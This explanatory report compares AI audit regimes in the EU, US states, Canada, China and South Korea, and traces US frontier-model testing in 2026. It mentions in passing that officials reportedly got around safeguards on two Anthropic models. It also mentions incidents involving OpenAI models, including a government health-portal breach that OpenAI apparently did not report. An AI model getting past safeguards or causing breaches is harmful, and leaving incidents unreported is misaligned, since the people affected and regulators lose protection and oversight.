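Testing for racial bias is difficult in Europe because data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The omnibus allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data when other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough to detect or correct bias. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The omnibus gives deployers a similar permission but expressly creates no duty for them to test.

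### Most providers assess themselves

The AI Act prescribes "internal control", a first-party audit, rather than an outside audit for high-risk systems in seven of the eight areas it lists. The provider checks its own quality management system and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements. It also confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark that also appears on toys and appliances, and registers the system.

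The exception is biometrics, which includes facial recognition. It is the only listed area in which notified bodies currently have a role, according to the omnibus's preamble. Even there, a provider can assess itself if it has fully applied European standards that cover the requirements. As of 21 October 2026, only the quality management standard was available, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. If the other standards are still missing in December 2027, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body.

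For products, the assessment follows the law on that type of product. The omnibus states that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body. If the product law allows self-assessment, the manufacturer can still choose it, provided it has applied standards that also cover all the AI requirements.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
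| Program that scores job applicants | The provider |
| Model that screens welfare claims | The provider |
| Facial recognition system that identifies people in a crowd | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the standards |
| Toy with an AI safety component | A notified body, or the manufacturer if it has applied standards covering everything |
| Software that warns doctors of sepsis | Usually a notified body, under medical device law |

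A notified body reviews the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can demand further tests or run its own, and it can examine the training data. It can inspect the trained model only if other reasonable means have not been enough to establish whether the system complies. If it refuses a certificate, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system. For biometric systems meant for the police or immigration authorities, a public supervisor does this review instead.

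The EU's legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because, as they explained in the Act's preamble, professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the risks of systems such as hiring software. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas. The shortage of qualified auditors makes this limit reasonable, but even honest self-assessment can miss serious faults, as it did with Epic's first sepsis model.

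A provider that concludes its system does not meet the requirements must not sell it. But the provider makes that judgment itself, and an authority might not look at the documents until something goes wrong. The public will see the declaration of conformity and a description of the system's purpose in the EU database, but not the test results. Entries for policing and migration systems go into a non-public section.

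Some deployers must do their own check. Public bodies, private companies providing public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authorities of the result. Amsterdam would have to do this for a new welfare model, but the supermarket chain would not have to for its hiring program.

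### The delay, and the systems that escape

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed areas and a year later for products. The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council agreed on it in May 2026 after failing to in April. The regulation is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for products. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the Council's final approval, calls this a "fixed timeline", so the duties start even if the remaining standards are not ready.

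Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. If the developer of the hiring program lawfully sells its first copy in the EU in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes that design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This rule gives developers a reason to release systems just before the deadline. It may also discourage them from correcting a biased system if the correction would count as a significant change. Software companies usually update their products often, so many may lose the exemption fairly soon, but a company could put off major changes for years.

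Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the omnibus for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave the EU more time. She is largely right about hiring software, since the provider will face much the same duties 16 months later, but the change for machinery is more substantial.

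### Colorado repeals its checks

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, would have gone further than New York's law. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes the developer's duty. Deployers also had to set up a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment, and repeat it every year and after any substantial change to the system.

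The supermarket chain would have had to record the hiring program's purpose, data, performance and any foreseeable risk of discrimination. The chain could have written the assessment itself and would not have had to publish it, but the attorney general could have demanded a copy. A bad result would not automatically have stopped the program, but it would have made it hard for the chain to argue later that it had used reasonable care. A company that completed all its paperwork would have been legally presumed to have used such care.

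Governor Jared Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the Colorado AI Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state then delayed the act's start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that Colorado was violating equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The Office of Legal Counsel used similar reasoning against the federal hiring guidelines two months later.

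The court never decided whether the 2024 act was constitutional. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On 27 April a magistrate judge ordered Weiser not to enforce the act against violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling.

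The legislature then replaced the act. The new bill passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. It leaves out the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, among other provisions, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*.

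From 1 January 2027, developers must instead give deployers documentation on a system's uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable.

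None of this requires anyone to test the system before using it. The hiring program's developer must disclose the limitations it knows about, but if it never calculates an impact ratio, it won't have a low one to disclose. The new law does cover more uses than New York's, because it applies whenever the program's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. A score that counts for 30% of the decision would probably qualify.

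Even these duties may start without enforcement. The US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) extended its order to any replacement law passed in the same session. Davis Wright Tremaine put xAI's filing deadline at 11 June, 28 days after the new law was signed, but the order's wording could also mean 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. Gibson (2026) listed *xAI v. Weiser* as ongoing on 1 June. If the order still stands on 1 January, it will protect companies from state enforcement for violations of the new law that day.

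The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules on 11 August and took comments until 26 October. An interim draft of 6 October kept the January start date, but the office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind the office, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect.

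### Canada scores its own systems

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to the federal government's own systems, such as those that help decide visa applications or benefit claims, but not to private employers. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issued it in 2019, and agencies have had to comply since April 2020.

An agency first completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire of roughly 100 questions. Some questions measure risk, such as how long a wrong decision would affect someone and whether the agency could reverse it, and others cover safeguards. Earning at least 80% of the available points for safeguards lowers the risk score by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level.

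| Impact level | Score | Peer review | Who makes the final decision on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | None | The system may |
| II | 26–50% | At least one outside reviewer or equivalent | The system may |
| III | 51–75% | At least one outside reviewer or equivalent | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Two expert reviewers, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A human |

A system with a raw score of 56% would be at level III. With enough safeguards, its score falls to 47.6% and it moves to level II, where it may decide cases without a human. The agency itself answers the questions about safeguards, so an optimistic answer can remove the requirement for human involvement, one of the strongest protections.

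Reviewers can be academics, experts from other government bodies or contractors. The agency chooses them, which makes the review closer to a second-party audit than a third-party one. Agencies must also test their data for unintended bias before launch. They must publish the completed questionnaire and a plain-language summary of the peer review. A level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval. At lower levels, a negative review does not by itself stop the agency from launching the system.

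Agencies have published few assessments. In April 2024, Joanna Redden's team at Western University in Ontario released a register of about 300 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tried, when the government's website held only about 20 impact assessments. As in New York, this comparison does not give a compliance rate, because many of the tools did not help make decisions about individuals and others were older than the directive.

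In 2018, the immigration department began testing a model that sorts visitor visa applications. It published an assessment in 2022, when it extended the model to applications from every country. The directive did not cover systems developed before April 2020 unless agencies changed them, so the department may have followed the rules while using the model for years without a public assessment.

An agency that ignores the directive faces internal management measures but no fine. However, the published questionnaires give outsiders more detail than the EU's database will.

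### China checks before public launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment of public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. These services include general chatbots in practice. The provider must file the assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and in practice cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing. Companies that use AI only internally are exempt, so a Chinese employer's private hiring tool would probably not need this check.

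The provider can do the assessment itself or hire a contractor. Unlike the EU, China has given assessors numerical pass marks. Under the technical requirements published in February 2024:

- people must check at least 4,000 samples of the training data and find at least 96% acceptable;
- at least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable;
- the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

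A national standard replaced these requirements in November 2025.

The pass marks help the regulator compare services, but they are not very demanding on safety. A chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The definition of "unacceptable" also differs from a Western auditor's. It includes discrimination and breaches of privacy, but the first category listed is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. A model could therefore fail for answering a political question accurately.

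The regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. It publishes their names and developers but not their test results or a list of rejected services. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the check keeps unsafe services, or merely politically inconvenient ones, off the market.

### California and South Korea

Since 1 January 2026, California's privacy regulator has required businesses to complete a risk assessment before they start using personal information in ways that pose a significant privacy risk. These include letting software replace human judgement in decisions about jobs, credit, housing or healthcare. For uses that began before 2026, businesses have until 31 December 2027. Each business weighs the risks against the benefits itself, and must show the assessment to the regulator on request but doesn't have to publish it. If recruiters genuinely review a hiring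 program's scores before deciding, the rules on automated decisions may not apply.

Separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, allow a court hearing a discrimination claim to consider whether the employer tested its software for bias, and how well. The rules do not require this testing, but they give employers a reason to do it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A business must review in advance whether its AI is "high-impact", a category that includes AI used in hiring and loan decisions. If it is, the business must manage the risks, provide human oversight and keep records. The business only has to "endeavour" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights beforehand, so this assessment is not binding, but government agencies must give preference to products that have had one. The government promised at least a year without fines while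 businesses adjust.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who checks | Against what | Does a failed check stop the system? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools (enforced since July 2023) | An auditor the employer hires | Impact ratios, with no minimum | No | A summary on the employer's website |
| EU, listed uses except biometrics (from 2 December 2027) | The provider | The AI Act's requirements, with no numerical limits | Yes, but the provider judges the result | Registration and declaration, without test results |
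| EU, biometrics (from 2 December 2027) | A notified body, or the provider if it has applied full standards | The same requirements | Yes | The same, except for police and migration systems |
| EU, AI in regulated products (from 2 August 2028) | Whoever the product law specifies | The AI Act and product safety law | Yes | Depends on the product |
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed May 2026, never enforced) | The deployer or its contractor | Foreseeable discrimination | Not automatically, but it could create liability | A general statement about the deployer's systems |
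| Colorado's 2026 act (from 1 January 2027) | Nobody | No prior test | Not applicable | Notices to the people affected |
| Canada, federal agencies (compliance since April 2020) | The agency, with reviewers from level II | A scored questionnaire and bias tests | Only if an approval the system needs is refused | The questionnaire and a summary of the review |
| China, public generative AI (since August 2023) | The provider or its contractor, then the regulator | Content and security rules with pass marks | Yes | A list of accepted services |
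| California, privacy rules (since January 2026) | The business using the system | Privacy risks weighed against benefits | Not automatically | Nothing |
| South Korea (since 22 January 2026) | The business | Whether the system is high-impact; a rights assessment is optional | No | No published assessment required |

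## Is US government testing of frontier models still voluntary?

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires developers to submit frontier models for testing before release, and those that do so have agreed to it. In China, by contrast, a public chatbot cannot launch until the regulator accepts the developer's filing. But in June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline three days after releasing them. Since then, developers have had more reason to worry about the consequences of displeasing the government.

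### From pledges to testing agreements

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems before release and let independent experts do some of the testing. The pledges set no pass mark for the tests and no penalty for companies that broke their promises.

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

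The first testing agreements date from 2024. The UK's institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The US institute is now CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department. The White House has recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally.

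In a typical test, the developer gives the institute access to a nearly finished model. The testers set it tasks in areas such as biology and hacking, compare its scores with earlier models' scores, and send the developer their findings. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model. The American agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so they cover little of what a bias auditor would look for.

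Google, Microsoft and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed voluntary testing agreements in May 2026, according to a news report reproduced in techyes' *Trump ai executive order*. By June, five companies had agreements. These voluntary agreements have outlasted the compulsory reporting that Biden ordered. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* counts them, along with the White House commitments, among the building blocks of a national safety system.

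### The order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration showed little interest in testing models until they became good at finding software flaws. In May 2026, company sources told the news site Axios they were cooperating with a new White House effort. The companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

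Trump declined to sign a draft of the resulting executive order in May because he was worried about stifling innovation, then signed a very similar one less than two weeks later. The only substantive difference Davis Wright Tremaine found was that the government's early access to a model had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the change as a victory for the AI industry.

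The order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is above the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

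The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing would be covered.
- If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model.
- The developer and the government can together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it next.

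In the passage that Ropes & Gray quotes, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The public might therefore wait longer than 30 days. But the review need not delay a release if the developer hands over the model while finishing its own tests.

The government's tests evaluate models but lack most other parts of an audit. The threshold determines which models get special attention, not which are safe enough to sell, and developers have no duty to fix what the testers find. The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, though CAISSI could still test it under its own agreements.

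Because the benchmark is secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, and outsiders cannot comment on the criteria. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to pass the benchmark, but Davis Wright Tremaine warns that it also lets the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That wording prevents officials from using the order's testing provisions as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not limit the government's powers under other laws, one of which the government used ten days later.

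### A framework the public has not seen

An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished the framework by 3 August and planned to discuss it with companies the next day (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official gave no details of its contents.

The White House had still not published the framework in September, when a group of organisations asked for its release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing rules for frontier AI, and that the public must be able to oversee a system the government uses to review models.

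Without the text, outsiders cannot check what a participating company agrees to, what the government does with a worrying result, or whether a company can withdraw. There is also no public list of participants to compare with the five companies that have CAISI agreements. Those five are the most likely to have joined, but a CAISI agreement is separate from the framework, in which the NSA has the main role.

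Keeping the benchmark secret is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tests could help attackers as well as developers. The case for withholding the rules on access, confidentiality and withdrawal is much weaker, since they would not teach anyone how to hack.

### The export order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic announced the order itself, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it by letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

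The order was about foreigners and did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic shut them down for all its customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

The government cited national security. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) relays reports that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. If so, the order resulted from a kind of red-teaming that was done or finished too late to affect the release. It would also have been a severe response to a common fault, since testers often get around the safeguards of frontier models. The government may have had other evidence that it did not disclose.

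The legal basis was export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. It can apply even within the United States, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. The government had not used these rules against a commercial AI model in this way before. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026). Anthropic therefore had little case law for predicting whether a court would uphold the order.

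The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. For 18 days, the department controlled whether Anthropic could offer its best models normally. This is the closest the United States has come to requiring approval for a frontier model, although the department acted after the models were released.

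It is hard to know how much of this was about safety. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration because it had resisted demands to loosen limits on military use of its models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and both sides had gone to court, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. The dispute does not show that the export order was a punishment, and the Commerce Department lifted the order within three weeks. But another developer could reasonably conclude that poor relations with the government are risky.

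### An accord, a task force and a deadline

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six companies promised to set up strong internal controls, to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and to have a board committee review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the accord as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

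Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way to enforce it. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, in a social media post. The name follows his instruction that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

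The SI Force seems to have no legal power of its own. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the day after Trump's post that he had not said what powers it would have. Its charter directs it to plan for threats from AI while "preventing overregulation". It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. According to Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026), the report should lead to recommendations on how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. None of these accounts mentions a statute or executive order that lets the group give orders to companies. A presidential task force can coordinate agencies and advise the president, but it needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private businesses.

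On 3 December the SI Force met the six companies and agreed dates for the September promises. The White House published the dates that evening. The main commitment, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, is that by 31 December 2026 each company will set up its own team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. By then, each company is also to announce how and when it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

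The December deadline is only for hiring an auditor. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, and the pledges remain voluntary, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, release a new model in January and receive its first audit report in the summer.

Oddly, the companies also have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors would presumably check. An auditor that starts in early January may have no agreed criteria to apply unless it brings its own. The company will then write the standards itself. It will also choose the auditor and probably pay it, as employers do in New York.

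Even so, an auditor under the accord would examine whether a company's controls work, including controls on models that only its own staff use, whereas CAISSI tests what a model can do under the testing agreements. Auditors with good access could find problems that a government test of a finished model would miss, like those behind the Hugging Face incident, but the available commitments do not guarantee such access.

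### Can a company refuse?

A company can legally refuse all of this except the export order, and some companies do seem to stay out of parts of the system. Microsoft has a testing agreement but is not among the accord's six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with testing agreements in June. These gaps are only weak evidence of how freely a company could refuse, because Meta and Nvidia may have signed agreements since, or the government may never have asked them.

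A company that has signed the accord can also break it. The most likely legal risk would then be Federal Trade Commission action against deceptive claims under consumer protection law. A developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would be an obvious target. Ferguson's place on the SI Force makes such action more plausible, but Trump left Ferguson's commission out of his list of agencies that would deal with AI misuse. A company that missed a deadline and admitted it would probably face no legal penalty.

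### What happens if it does?

None of the voluntary arrangements has a published penalty for refusing. The pressure comes from the government's other powers over the same companies, including its power as a customer. SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others have agreements to supply AI to the Pentagon. A June 2026 memo lets national security agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy aims, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Those aims concern how the government uses AI, not whether companies submit models for testing, so the memo shows the government's bargaining power without penalizing companies that refuse a test.

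Both law firms expect the framework to become somewhat less voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray warns that a voluntary framework can become the standard of care once most of the industry has joined, and that companies outside it may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether the government will use its review period to win concessions. The firms made these predictions in June, before anyone had used the framework, and law firms have an interest in getting clients to take new rules seriously.

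The export order is the strongest evidence of pressure, but it does not show that refusing a test leads to punishment. Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to share its models with the federal government and still received the order, so taking part evidently did not protect it. A developer might still see early access as an easy precaution, because officials who find a problem before release can raise it privately. If they find it afterwards, customers may lose access, for an unknown period, to a product they already depend on.

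### Can the government stop a release?

It cannot do so under the June order or the accord, but the export order suggests that it can under other law, at least for a while. If the Commerce Department had sent the same letter on 8 June, Anthropic could not lawfully have offered either model to foreign nationals on 9 June and would probably have postponed the whole release.

That power depends on a national security argument, so it would be of little use against a model that discriminates against job applicants. It applies to foreigners, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality might still release a model to Americans. A court could also decide that export law does not extend this far.

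| Arrangement | Can a company refuse? | What refusal costs | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements with the federal centre (since August 2024) | Yes | No penalty | No |
| June 2026 order and August framework | Yes | No published penalty; possible informal pressure | No |
| September 2026 accord, with auditors due by 31 December | Yes | Reputation; perhaps a lawsuit over deceptive claims | No |
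| Export controls (used 12–30 June 2026) | No | Civil or criminal penalties | Yes for foreign nationals, and in practice for everyone |

Government testing is still voluntary in law, but a developer that refuses it may face government action. Developers do not have to wait for the government's permission to release a model, and most releases have gone ahead without a public dispute, so calling the system de facto approval is accurate only for the 18 days in June.

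A developer is in one respect worse off than it would be under a licensing law, which would normally specify what the developer has to show, how long officials can take and how to appeal. Anthropic got a letter on a Friday and had to negotiate. The public is no better informed. The benchmark is secret and the framework is unpublished, so a hospital or bank cannot learn from either whether the model it is about to buy did well in the government's tests.

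## Which laws and bills require independent audits of frontier developers?

As of early December 2026, no US law in force requires frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Illinois enacted the first such requirement in July 2026, and its audits start in 2028. A bill in Congress would create a national requirement.

These laws and bills mostly require an audit of the company, in which the auditor checks whether it follows its frontier AI framework, the document it publishes on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. This differs from an audit of a model, in which the auditor examines one system and judges whether it is safe enough to release.

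Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model on questions about biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above 80%. A new model scores 75%, so the developer releases it. An auditor who checks only compliance would find that the developer kept its promise. The model could still be dangerous if the questions were too easy to refuse or the 80% limit was too high, but the auditor would have no reason to report either problem. A developer that skipped the test would fail the same audit even if its model was harmless.

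The timing also differs, because an audit of a model must finish before release to prevent harm, while auditors usually examine a company once a year. If an auditor reported on OpenAI every December, its 2026 report would cover Astra three months after customers began using it. But an audit of the company can also cover models that only its staff use, and procedures whose faults can affect every model the company builds.

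### Illinois requires the first audits

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill, describes the law's main duties in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (28 October 2026). A developer must publish a framework, updated every year, that covers how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems from attack and governs itself. Before deploying a new or modified frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report. It must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments.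 The law also sets rules for the yearly audit, covering what the auditor may see, how long the developer keeps the results and what it publishes.

Developers have to publish only the transparency report before a release, and they write it themselves. An auditor in 2028 could check afterwards whether a developer ran the tests it had promised and described the results accurately. That prospect may discourage developers from misreporting tests, but the audit will come too late to keep an unsafe model off the market.

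A developer also has some control over how hard the audit is to pass, because it writes the framework. If it replaces "we will hold back any model that scores above 80%" with "we will consider the results carefully", an auditor will find it almost impossible to show a violation. The Federal Trade Commission's privacy assessments have the same weakness. Publishing the framework helps a little, because outsiders can compare it with last year's version and see which promises the developer has removed.

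### California, New York and Virginia

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require a yearly audit. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, large developers must publish a framework that includes independent assessments, but they largely decide what those assessments involve. The law defines catastrophic risks as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

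The reasoning behind SB 53 is that legislators know too little to write detailed rules but could do harm by waiting. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that the law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, while the government checks their claims. Later laws can then draw on what the government learns. Ziosi et al. expect California to need stronger evaluation and assessment, so they treat SB 53 as a first step.

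Like California, New York relies on disclosure and does not require audits. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

California and Virginia have begun regulating auditors instead. The Transparency Coalition describes three laws from 2026:

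- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private auditors that a government licenses or recognises.
- California's AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone who is not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to recommend a way of licensing IVOs. If the commission does so on time, legislators could consider a bill in early 2027.

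None of the three requires a developer to hire an auditor. They may still affect Illinois audits, because most large American developers have their headquarters in California, and an auditor who examines one there for an Illinois audit may have to register. Registration alone, like Gujarat's licensing, would do little to keep auditors honest.

### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. The digital omnibus did not change these dates.

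The developer must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties concern the model more than the company, so the EU comes closer to requiring a pre-release model audit than any US state does, although the developer can do the evaluation itself.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's binding duties, which may not involve an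 outside evaluator.

The duty to report incidents shows the difficulty of relying on developers to report on themselves. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, describes two incidents in 2026 that involved OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not report the first, at the software service RubyGems in May, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the second, a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers. An auditor with access to a developer's incident records could at least see which incidents the developer had decided not to report.

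### Which developers would the FRONTIER Act cover?

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four other members. The bill is numbered H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft the two had released seven weeks earlier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that they kept only the part about overseeing frontier models. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Nat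 Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, also had concerns about that draft. She praised the July bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases, but still wanted improvements.

Legislators have revised the bill since July, so what follows describes it as introduced. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places them in three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

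| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit, and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Every developer in the table must publish a report on each new model by the time it is deployed and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

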